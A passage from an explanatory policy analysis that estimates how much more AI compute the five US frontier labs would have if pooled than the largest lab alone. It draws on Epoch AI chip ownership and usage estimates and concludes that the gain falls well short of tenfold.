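# How much more computing power the US frontier AI labs have together than the largest one alone

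## What is the claim about pooling, and what would test it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the kind of arithmetic that AI models run on. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them in data centers by the hundred thousand, and the computing capacity the chips provide ("compute") is one of the main inputs to building a more capable model. The frontier labs are the five US developers with the most compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

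The five labs compete, and each develops its models on chips it owns or rents. Several writers on AI policy think the US government may end this arrangement by merging the labs into one national project or by giving one lab the others' chips. Part of the attraction is scale, since a merged project would have all five labs' compute. It is harder than it looks to say how much more model development this would allow than the best-equipped lab could do alone. People in this field tend to count growth in orders of magnitude, so a tenfold gain is the natural benchmark, though a demanding one.

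### Runs, chips and three ways of counting

Training produces a model by feeding it large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters so that its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or do other work. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 4 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in July 2025.

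The final training run is the run that produces a released model, including the later refinement that developers call post-training. A lab's research compute is all the compute it uses for that run and for the work leading up to it, such as experiments, failed attempts and generating artificial training data.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. An Amazon Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, is 0.66 H100e, and an Nvidia GB200 is about 2.5.

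*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional but heavily quantified scenario of the next few years. It uses a slightly different measure, "total processing performance", on which an H100 scores about 15,800. That is 1,979 times 8, the number of bits, so the two measures at least start from the same figure for an H100.

Both are theoretical peak speeds. The share of peak speed that a real workload achieves is its utilization, which Berg and Ho assume is 40% for training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 6.8 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits. An H100 works half as fast at 16 bits, so the total is 3.4 × 10^26, close to the estimate for Grok 3. H100e is a rougher guide to inference, where the speed at which a chip reads its memory often matters more, and Dean uses memory bandwidth instead when he models inference.

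Chips can be counted by who owns them or by who uses them. Owned compute means the chips a company has bought, whoever runs work on them. Used compute means the chips available to a lab for its own research, training and inference, whether it owns or rents them. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (the largest data-center owners: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on such companies for nearly all of theirs. A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's owned compute and OpenAI's used compute, so adding those two totals counts it twice. Epoch AI's figures for used compute avoid this in Google's case by leaving out the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

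Operational compute is narrower still, since it counts only chips that are installed and running, not those sold but still in transit or waiting for a building. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold. This lag matters because the stock of chips is growing very fast. If it grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean projects, a half-year lag means that a third of all the chips ever sold are not yet running. Comparing everybody's purchases with one lab's running chips would then inflate the result by half.

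### Who expects a gain, and how large a gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, makes the most sweeping prediction in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He also expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and the government. Most of his case concerns espionage, safety and who should command a technology of military importance. He brings up compute when he discusses competition with authoritarian states, where he says the West should combine its efforts and "use every GPU we can find".

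He doesn't say how many times more compute the labs would have together than the largest one has alone. That would be hard to work out from what he wrote, because he doesn't separate the chips the labs already have from a "trillion-dollar cluster" that Congress would fund. Only combining the existing chips counts as pooling, because a government willing to spend trillions on chips could also spend the money on a single company's data centers without merging any labs.

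Hadshar and Davidson are more skeptical of the idea. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they ask what would follow if all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) moved into one project. At first sight, the benefit they call "compute amalgamation" should follow. Putting all Western compute together would speed up development and lengthen the US lead over China, which would leave time to slow down later for safety. But they list ways the speedup could be offset. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might centralize in response or try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

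The paper doesn't give a multiple either. Its summary table lists "How much bigger will a single project be?" as an open question under information security.

In a discussion after the essay was published, a reader objected that management could matter more than chips, and that a poorly run organization with, say, ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one. One of the authors tentatively agreed that consolidation might slow things down. The author admitted to not having thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have, and could imagine changing their mind if the answer were "lots more". The size of the gain therefore mattered to the conclusion, but nobody in the discussion had worked it out.

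Berg and Ho describe a national project that the government starts, that combines private AI resources, and that spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Using a budget calculation based on this description, they estimate that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run up to July 2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4.

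Neither figure measures pooling. Both compare a future run with finished ones, so they include more than two years of growth in chip production that would have happened anyway. The article also contains an easily misread factor of ten, which compares an older forecast with one that uses newer data. Berg and Ho find that a data center of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model ten times as large as Aschenbrenner had estimated.

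The number relevant to pooling is in Berg and Ho's last endnote. They estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute under the largest project by 4 to 5, if the power supply cannot grow any faster and the project devotes the same fraction of its compute to its largest run as before. They say this would move progress forward by "about a year", which fits the fourfold annual growth in training compute that they take as the normal trend. They do not show which companies' chips they added up, but they give an explicit multiple for the right comparison, and it is about half of ten.

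The other usable figures come from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario backed by a spreadsheet. In it, the leading US developer is an invented company called OpenBrain, which has 20% of the world's compute by August 2027. The White House draws up a contingency plan in case China catches up. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defense, to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50%, or 2.5 times what it had. The AI Futures Project estimates that all US companies together have 70% of world compute, so pooling everything would give OpenBrain at most 3.5 times its original share. In one of the scenario's two endings, the government does something similar. A commenter recounts in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that the president shuts down the AGI projects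 of the five trailing companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain.

Dean's supplement allows a check that stays with the labs. For the end of 2027 he projects the following shares of world compute: 20% for OpenAI, which he assumes to be the leader, 16% for Google's AGI work, 12% for xAI, 11% for Anthropic and 6% for Meta's AGI work. The sum is 65%, or 3.25 times the leader's share. (The xAI figure is a little odd. Dean has xAI using only chips that it owns, and elsewhere he projects that it will own 9%. With 9% the ratio drops to 3.1.)

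In the scenario, OpenBrain decides two months before the contingency plan to keep improving its existing model rather than start new giant training runs. Dean accordingly has the share of the leader's compute used for training runs fall to 20% by late 2027, while the share used for research experiments rises to 35%. The factor of 2.5 is therefore a gain in total compute, much of which would go into faster research. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone would use the seized chips for one enormous training run.

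US official bodies have so far proposed less than any of these writers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the passage that Berg and Ho quote does not mention pooling. A search of news coverage up to late November 2026 found no US official body proposing to pool the labs' compute, but did not cover the commission's 2025 and 2026 reports. The nearest development is a private one that leaves the labs separate. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* (2026) describes a company, National Compute, that is joining capacity from several providers into a grid and plans to donate $100 million in computing credits to a federal science program.

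### The test

A claim about pooling needs a baseline, and the fair one is the largest run that the best-equipped lab could do by itself on the same date. The size of any run is a product:

run size = chips × share × peak speed × length × utilization

"Chips" is the developer's whole fleet in H100e. "Share" is the fraction of the fleet that works on the run. "Peak speed" is that of one H100, "length" is the duration of the run in seconds, and "utilization" is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Write this out once for the merged project and once for the largest lab alone, then divide. Peak speed cancels, provided both train at the same numerical precision, and four factors remain:

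gain = (combined chips ÷ largest lab's chips) × (change in share) × (change in length) × (change in utilization)

The first factor is the labs' combined computing power divided by the largest lab's. Each "change" is the value for the merged project divided by the value for the largest lab alone, so it equals 1 if pooling makes no difference.

In a hypothetical case, the labs together have three times as many chips as the largest lab. The merged project uses 40% of its chips for a 120-day training run, while the largest lab alone would have used 20% of its chips for 100 days. The merged project's utilization is a tenth lower because its chips are of different makes and sit in distant data centers. Its run therefore gets 3 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.9, or about 6.5, times as much computation.

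The first factor, the ratio of the labs' combined computing power to the largest lab's, can't exceed the number of labs, because no lab has more than the largest. Pooling alone can therefore give five labs at most a fivefold gain, and only if they are all equal. If the leader has twice as much computing power as each of the other four, the gain is threefold. The ratio equals 1 divided by the leader's share of the total, so for pooling alone to give a factor of ten, the leader could hold no more than a tenth of the total, which requires at least ten labs.

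The share, length and utilization of the run have to supply the rest. How much that is depends on where the ratio lies:

| Who pools | Combined-to-largest ratio | What the other three factors must multiply to for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain and the trailing companies' data centers (AI Futures Project) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Five labs at the end of 2027, as Dean projects them | 3.25 | 3.1 |
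| All US companies in August 2027 (AI Futures Project) | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| A consolidated US project (Berg and Ho) | 4 to 5 | 2.5 to 2.0 |
| Five equal labs | 5 | 2.0 |

These ratios are projections and round guesses, and estimates of the actual fleets may change them. But a tenfold claim has to be supported by the last column, and the three factors behind it are not equally promising.

Utilization seems more likely to fall than to rise when chips of different makes have to work together over long distances. The length of a run has little to do with pooling, since any lab can extend a run if it is willing to wait for the result. Pooling could increase the share of the fleet given to a run, but only up to the whole fleet. If the lone lab would have used 40%, the share can rise by at most a factor of 2.5. The lone lab could also raise its own share without a merger, by postponing experiments or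 turning customers away.

A merger could still help. Five competing labs each run their own experiments, presumably with a good deal of overlap, and each serves its own customers for fear of losing them to the other four. A single project could drop the duplicate experiments and might face less commercial pressure. This effect would have to be large for merging five labs to produce a tenfold gain.

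The other way to get past the limit of five is to pool more than the labs' own chips. "Every GPU we can find" covers far more than those, as does Berg and Ho's estimate of the hardware in the United States. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other customers, and Google and Meta run advertising and recommendation systems on theirs. Counting those chips brings the number of holders above five, so the limit no longer applies. But the government would then be requisitioning the computing capacity of the wider economy, which is a much larger step than merging five developers.

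Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even a project that had taken over every AI chip running in the world then, including China's, would have had only about seven to ten times as much compute as OpenAI was already using.

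## How much AI computing power does each company own?

No company publishes a full count of the AI chips it owns. But chipmakers report their revenue, and Epoch AI uses those reports to work out how many chips each maker has sold and who bought them. Its ownership dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The figures run from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025.

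### From chip sales to owners

The first step is to estimate chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases its estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. For Nvidia, it essentially divides revenue by price. Assuming a price of about $25,000 per chip, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and similar H200s in the third quarter of 2024. The 90% interval is 676,000 to 930,000, so even for the dominant supplier, a single quarter's sales are uncertain by roughly 15% in either direction.

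The next step is to divide the chips among buyers. Nvidia doesn't reveal how much each customer spends, but it reports the combined share of data-center revenue from its largest customers. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to its top five, which are the five hyperscalers according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

The shares for individual companies are analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI averages such estimates and converts them to shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue. For 2024, this gives 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

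Epoch AI had no new analyst estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's output for 2025, so it used capital spending instead. The gap matters because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year as in 2024. If Meta had still been buying only 11% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling share of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

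Oracle spent about half as much as Meta on capital goods ($35 billion against $72 billion). But Oracle leases its data centers, so a larger proportion of its spending went to equipment, and Epoch AI gives it a share of 7% to 8%. Amazon and Google rise to about 9% each, while Microsoft stays at 21%. All these shares must also be consistent with Nvidia's statements about its largest customers as a group. Epoch AI calls this "an exercise in reconciliation", and another analyst could reasonably have set several shares a percentage point or two higher or lower.

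A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers get lower prices. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the number of chips they get per dollar exceeds the market average by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, so Microsoft, which accounts for 21% of the revenue, gets about 22% of the chips. Epoch AI applies these shares only to chips for markets outside China, because US hyperscalers have no use for the slower chips Nvidia designed to comply with export controls.

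Google develops its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers their number from Broadcom's revenue, using assumptions about Broadcom's profit margin and which TPU generations it was shipping. Through 2025, Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, which rented them to customers but did not sell them. It also assigns all Trainium and Inferentia chips to Amazon, which owns both product lines. AMD's chips are a smaller category, and the estimates of who owns them are less certain. Epoch AI's central guess is that Meta bought half of the relevant AMD models in 2025, with a range of 30% to 60%.

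Epoch AI bases its estimate for xAI on data center capacity rather than chip sales. It estimates that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the company's two large data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, had about 550,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. This method will usually underestimate what xAI owned, because it mostly misses chips that had arrived but weren't yet working.

The intervals come from Monte Carlo sampling. Epoch AI repeats a calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the errors for different companies can be correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle probably all own more, and the proportions between them hardly change. Google, the largest owner, is the exception because most of its capacity consists of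 TPUs, so an error in the TPU estimate doesn't cancel out when other companies' fleets are compared with Google's.

### The fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Morris's *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute*, a Financial Times report on the same data, gives 3.8 million for TPUs and 1.3 million for GPUs. (These figures must be in H100e rather than physical chips, since they add up to Epoch AI's total.) Epoch AI puts Meta at 2.3 million. It calculates that the five hyperscalers together own 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14.2 million of roughly 20 million H100e.

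Subtracting Google's and Meta's computing power leaves 6.9 million H100e, which the estimates above let us divide roughly among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, at 0.66 H100e each, come to 0.9 million. If the other 6 million is divided in proportion to the three companies' shares of Nvidia's 2025 sales, Microsoft has 3.3 million, Amazon has 2.4 million including its Trainium2 chips, and Oracle has 1.2 million.

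Google's fleet provides a second way to estimate the other companies' computing power. If 9% of Nvidia's sales corresponds to 1.3 million H100e, then Microsoft has about 3.0 million, Amazon 2.2 million and Oracle 1.1 million. This method ignores AMD's chips, which probably explains part of the difference between the two estimates for Microsoft.

| Owner | AI chips owned at the end of 2025, million H100e | Range, and what it reflects |
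|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.4 to 5.8 (90% interval for TPUs, with GPUs fixed at 1.3) |
| Microsoft | 3.3 | 3.0 to 3.3 (the two calculations above) |
| Amazon | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.4 (the two calculations above) |
| Meta | 2.3 | Central estimate only |
| Oracle | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 (the two calculations above) |
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% of the world total |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.87 (90% interval) |
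| xAI | 0.55 | Running chips only, so probably low |
| World | about 20 | Central estimate only |

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. The ranges for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle reflect only the difference between two simple calculations, and the real uncertainty is wider. For example, when Epoch AI modeled Microsoft's capital spending directly, it estimated that Microsoft accounted for 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue rather than 21%. The lower share would reduce Microsoft's total by nearly half a million H100e.

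The five hyperscalers together own about 2.8 times as much AI computing power as Google, the largest of them (14.2 ÷ 5). Adding xAI raises the ratio to just under 3, and adding CoreWeave as well raises it to 3.1. If the other fleets are held constant, the five-company ratio is 3.1 with Google's fleet at the bottom of its range and 2.6 with it at the top.

All the AI chips in the world amount to four times what Google, the largest owner, has. Excluding the roughly 5% that are Chinese-owned lowers this to 3.8 times. Consolidation therefore could not have given Google ten times as much hardware in 2025.

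However, these figures cover each company's whole fleet, including the chips that Google rents out or uses for search and advertising. A project that took over all five fleets would have 2.8 times as much hardware as Google, and well over 2.8 times as much as Google's AI lab could use.

The amounts have also grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than half of Google's TPU stock nine months earlier.

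Not all of those TPUs went to Google. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* describes Google's decision to start selling TPU systems to outside customers, including Anthropic, which wanted at least a million of the chips. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom aimed to deliver one gigawatt's worth during 2026. That is about 600,000 of the newest TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e, by Epoch AI's conversion. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's deployment for Anthropic was under way by September and that it had begun shipping OpenAI's own chip. Assigning every TPU to Google works for 2025, but an estimate for 2026 will have to count Anthropic's separately.

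### Chips sold and chips running

The world total of 20 million H100e counts chips that their makers have booked as sold. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers. The servers then go to a cloud company, which has to install them in a building with enough power and cooling before anyone can run a model on them.

In May 2025, CoreWeave reported that the last stage, installation, took about three months. By the end of the year, it said it had deployed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips "within weeks" of getting access to the finished data centers.

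Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists sales for the last quarter of 2025 of 2.96 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The total of 4.5 million is more than a fifth of all the capacity sold since 2022.

If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, none of those sold in the fourth quarter were running at the end of the year. The operational total was then about 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the amount chipmakers had sold by the end of September. With a two-quarter lag, it was about 12 million. Google's own fleet falls from 5 million H100e to around 4 million with the one-quarter lag.

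The right lag is uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that only about 8% of CoreWeave's capacity was waiting for installation at the end of 2025 (781,000 of its 852,000 H100e were running), while a one-quarter lag puts the idle share of the world's chips at 20%. But CoreWeave's wait begins when it buys the chips, and Nvidia may have booked the sale to a server manufacturer well before then. Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Nvidia hasn't sold or delivered yet. Nvidia's total inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

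The lag between buying chips and running them barely affects the ratio between companies if they all wait about equally long. Google's share, 4 million out of 16 million, is still a quarter. But dividing the 14.2 million H100e the five hyperscalers had bought by the 4 million Google had running gives a ratio of 3.6, while comparing like with like gives 2.8.

### Owners and tenants

Popular rankings often group each lab with the cloud company best known for backing it, which is misleading. For example, a Voronoi ranking with data up to mid-2024 has a single entry for "Microsoft (including OpenAI)". OpenAI rents only some of Microsoft's chips, so the entry includes hardware that serves other customers, and it omits the chips OpenAI rents elsewhere, mainly from Oracle and CoreWeave. Grouping Amazon with Anthropic would also be misleading.

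A data center's computing power can be hard to assign to one company. OpenAI uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, but Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and two other companies, Crusoe and Blue Owl, own all or part of the site. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips by September 2025, roughly half of everything Oracle had bought from Nvidia that year. An analyst who counts OpenAI's computing power as Microsoft's would have to either assign those chips to the wrong company or count them twice.

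Anthropic uses a very large Amazon campus in Indiana and also rents TPUs and other chips from Google. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, a direct competitor. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately in its data on the largest data centers, with SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Adding what SpaceXAI owns to what Anthropic uses would count the whole site twice.

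The resulting error can be fairly large. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably at least 1 million. Nearly all of those chips belonged either to CoreWeave or to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google, whose chips are already included in the hyperscalers' total of 14.2 million. Adding the two labs' chips to that total would raise it to 16.9 million and the ratio from 2.8 to 3.4.

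The large companies also rent computing power from one another. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI assigns all such chips to the company that provides them, though it doesn't apply strict legal criteria for ownership. For instance, it assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of the site.

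A government that merged OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 would mostly have acquired contracts to rent chips, which cloud companies would still have owned.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it doesn't capture other differences between chips. For example, Epoch AI counts an H200 as exactly one H100e in its sales data, although an H200 has considerably more memory than an H100. Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in how reliable their software is, so an H100e of AMD chips may be more or less useful than an H100e of TPUs, depending on the job.

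H100e can be far off as a measure of inference capacity. Epoch AI's data for November 2026 show that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The newer chips evidently improved in ways that H100e doesn't capture.

The unit also does not account for networking. A thousand H100s count as 1,000 H100e whether they are in separate servers or in one tightly linked cluster, but only the cluster is suited to a large training run.

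The ratio depends on the unit used to measure computing power, because Google's lead comes from its TPUs, while the other four companies' fleets are mostly Nvidia chips. As an illustration, if a TPU did 20% less useful work relative to an Nvidia chip than their rated speeds imply, the five-company ratio would rise from 2.8 to about 3.2. If it did 20% more, the ratio would fall to 2.6.

Epoch AI omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. However, heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* reports that Meta operated around 1.5 million of its own chips in 2024, as many as Google, while Microsoft had 200,000. These chips are slow, though. If Meta's matched Amazon's first generation, at about 0.19 H100e each, 1.5 million of them would add 0.3 million H100e to the total and raise the ratio from 2.8 to 2.9.

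### Checking the estimates

The ownership figures look better confirmed than they are because many sources repeat them. Voronoi's charts, the Financial Times report and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) all draw on Epoch AI's estimates. heise appears to be independent, but its figure of 224,000 Nvidia chips for Meta is identical to the Omdia estimate that Epoch AI uses as an input.

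*Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts Nvidia's 2023 production at about a million H100e. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for that year add up to 1.1 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both rely on Nvidia's revenue.

Commercial research firms have their own data. For example, Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026) covers shipments of GPUs and of the hyperscalers' own chips. Epoch AI relies on the parts of such research that are public, and warns readers not to treat its work as a substitute for the rest.

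One of the more convincing checks uses Meta's own purchasing plans. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) that year. That would have been about 12.5% of all the Hopper chips Nvidia sold that year, reasonably close to the analysts' 11%, although Meta never confirmed that it met the target.

CoreWeave allows a stricter test because it publishes its power capacity. Converting that capacity to computing power, using the Abilene data center as a guide, gives 734,000 H100e running, compared with 781,000 by the main method. Epoch AI's chip count for CoreWeave, multiplied by typical rental prices, implies revenue of $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion.

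Google's TPUs affect the ratio far more than CoreWeave does, and the estimate of their computing power has been less stable. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales records that Epoch raised this estimate by 36% in January, after experts advised that Google had moved to newer TPU generations faster than Epoch had assumed. Under the old assumptions, Google would have about 2.8 million H100e in TPUs, below the current 90% interval, and about 4.1 million H100e in total. The five-company ratio would be about 3.2.

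In March, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million because it could now use volumes that Amazon had disclosed. In January, it had said in a note in its data that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million. Epoch AI also describes xAI's 550,000 H100e as between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia compute of each of the four largest hyperscalers, but 550,000 is over 40% of the 1.3 million at Google.

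Epoch AI first estimated that the five hyperscalers owned about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and now estimates 71%. A correction probably explains the change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip ownership says that until mid-April, Oracle's Nvidia chips were not subtracted from the "Other" category. This inflated the world total by about a million H100e, to 21 million, and the five companies' 14.2 million is 68% of that. The mistake did not affect the ratio of the five companies' combined compute to Google's.

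## How much computing power does each frontier lab use?

Merging the labs would pool the chips they use, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each lab had at its disposal in December 2025:

| Lab | Chips used, million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
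| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's fleet, times a largely guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's fleet, times a largely guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Its two known data centers |
| All five | 6.13 | | Sum of the medians |

The estimates include every chip that a lab could have used, even if it sat idle for a while. Hardly any chip should be counted twice, so the labs' estimates can safely be added together. Even Colossus 1 is counted only once, because Anthropic didn't start renting it until May 2026.

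Each estimate, like the ownership figures, is the median of a Monte Carlo model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in the inputs, and the amount of guesswork varies a lot between labs. The estimate for OpenAI starts from a number the company published, while the most important input for DeepMind and Meta is closer to an informed guess.

### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has published its capacity year by year, and it used units of electrical power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. She argued that revenue had grown in step with compute, but didn't say exactly what the gigawatts measure.

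Friar's power figure could refer to the computing equipment alone (IT power) or to the whole site including cooling, which uses 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on Friar having meant IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes it. If Friar meant whole sites, OpenAI may have had only slightly more than a million H100e, which would be hard to reconcile with its spending.

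The model starts from 1,900 megawatts (MW) and allows for this ambiguity, for rounding of up to 50 MW either way, and for errors in OpenAI's own total. The last adjustment is skewed slightly upward. The resulting median is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

The number of chips that power could run depends on the type of chip. OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively in 2025, and it mostly rents them on multi-year contracts, so chips stay in its fleet once they arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.

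Two generations of chip dominate the mix. An H100 or H200, of the Hopper generation, accounts for 1,275 watts of server power. A GB200, of the newer Blackwell generation, accounts for 1,833 watts. Other IT equipment adds about 14%, which gives:

Hopper: 1,275 × 1.14 ≈ 1,453 watts for 1 H100e, or 688 H100e per MW

Blackwell: 1,833 × 1.14 ≈ 2,090 watts for 2.53 H100e, or about 1,210 H100e per MW

A megawatt of Blackwells thus provides about 1.8 times as much computing power as a megawatt of Hoppers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell, according to the model. On that mix, 1,950 MW would run about 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells:

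680,000 + (460,000 × 2.53) ≈ 1.84 million H100e

The published median is 1.74 million. Most of the difference is probably due to A100s, an older and less efficient chip that the full model includes and this simplified mix does not. The estimate also depends on the installation lag. If chips took longer to install, fewer of the Blackwells sold in 2025 were running by December, and the same power represents fewer H100e. Uncertainty about the lag alone could lower the estimate by 17% or raise it by 16%.

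OpenAI's spending provides a second estimate of its computing power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising, the 2025 total understates the annual rate by the end of the year, which would have been about $24 billion if growth was smooth. Epoch AI calculates a year-end rate in a similar way, converts it to chips using rental prices, and gets 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power.

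The implied price is about $1.70 per H100e-hour, a little above the $1.30 to $1.60 suggested by a SemiAnalysis survey of long rental contracts in August 2025. At $1.60 an hour, $24 billion a year would rent almost exactly as many chips as the power model estimates. This close match is partly luck, because the interval for the spending method runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The two methods' estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, and estimating a year-end fleet from a year's spending takes more assumptions.

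Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 provides a looser check. Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1.74 million would be up to 13% of the total, which seems meaningful.

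One possible omission is larger than the gap between the two methods. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the chips it uses for this are probably not in OpenAI's 1.9 GW. They might add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. In 2025, OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue from this business, but it couldn't have reassigned the chips to research. Leaving them out seems right if the question is what OpenAI could train. (For Anthropic, Epoch AI does include such chips, because Anthropic pays for them, but they make up only about a tenth of its total.)

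### DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Google doesn't disclose how many chips DeepMind gets. Epoch AI starts from what Google owned at the end of 2025, a median of 4.98 million H100e, and assumes that 69% was installed and running. This leaves 3.42 million. (A flat lag of one quarter would leave about 4 million, but the newer model allows for lags of up to two quarters.)

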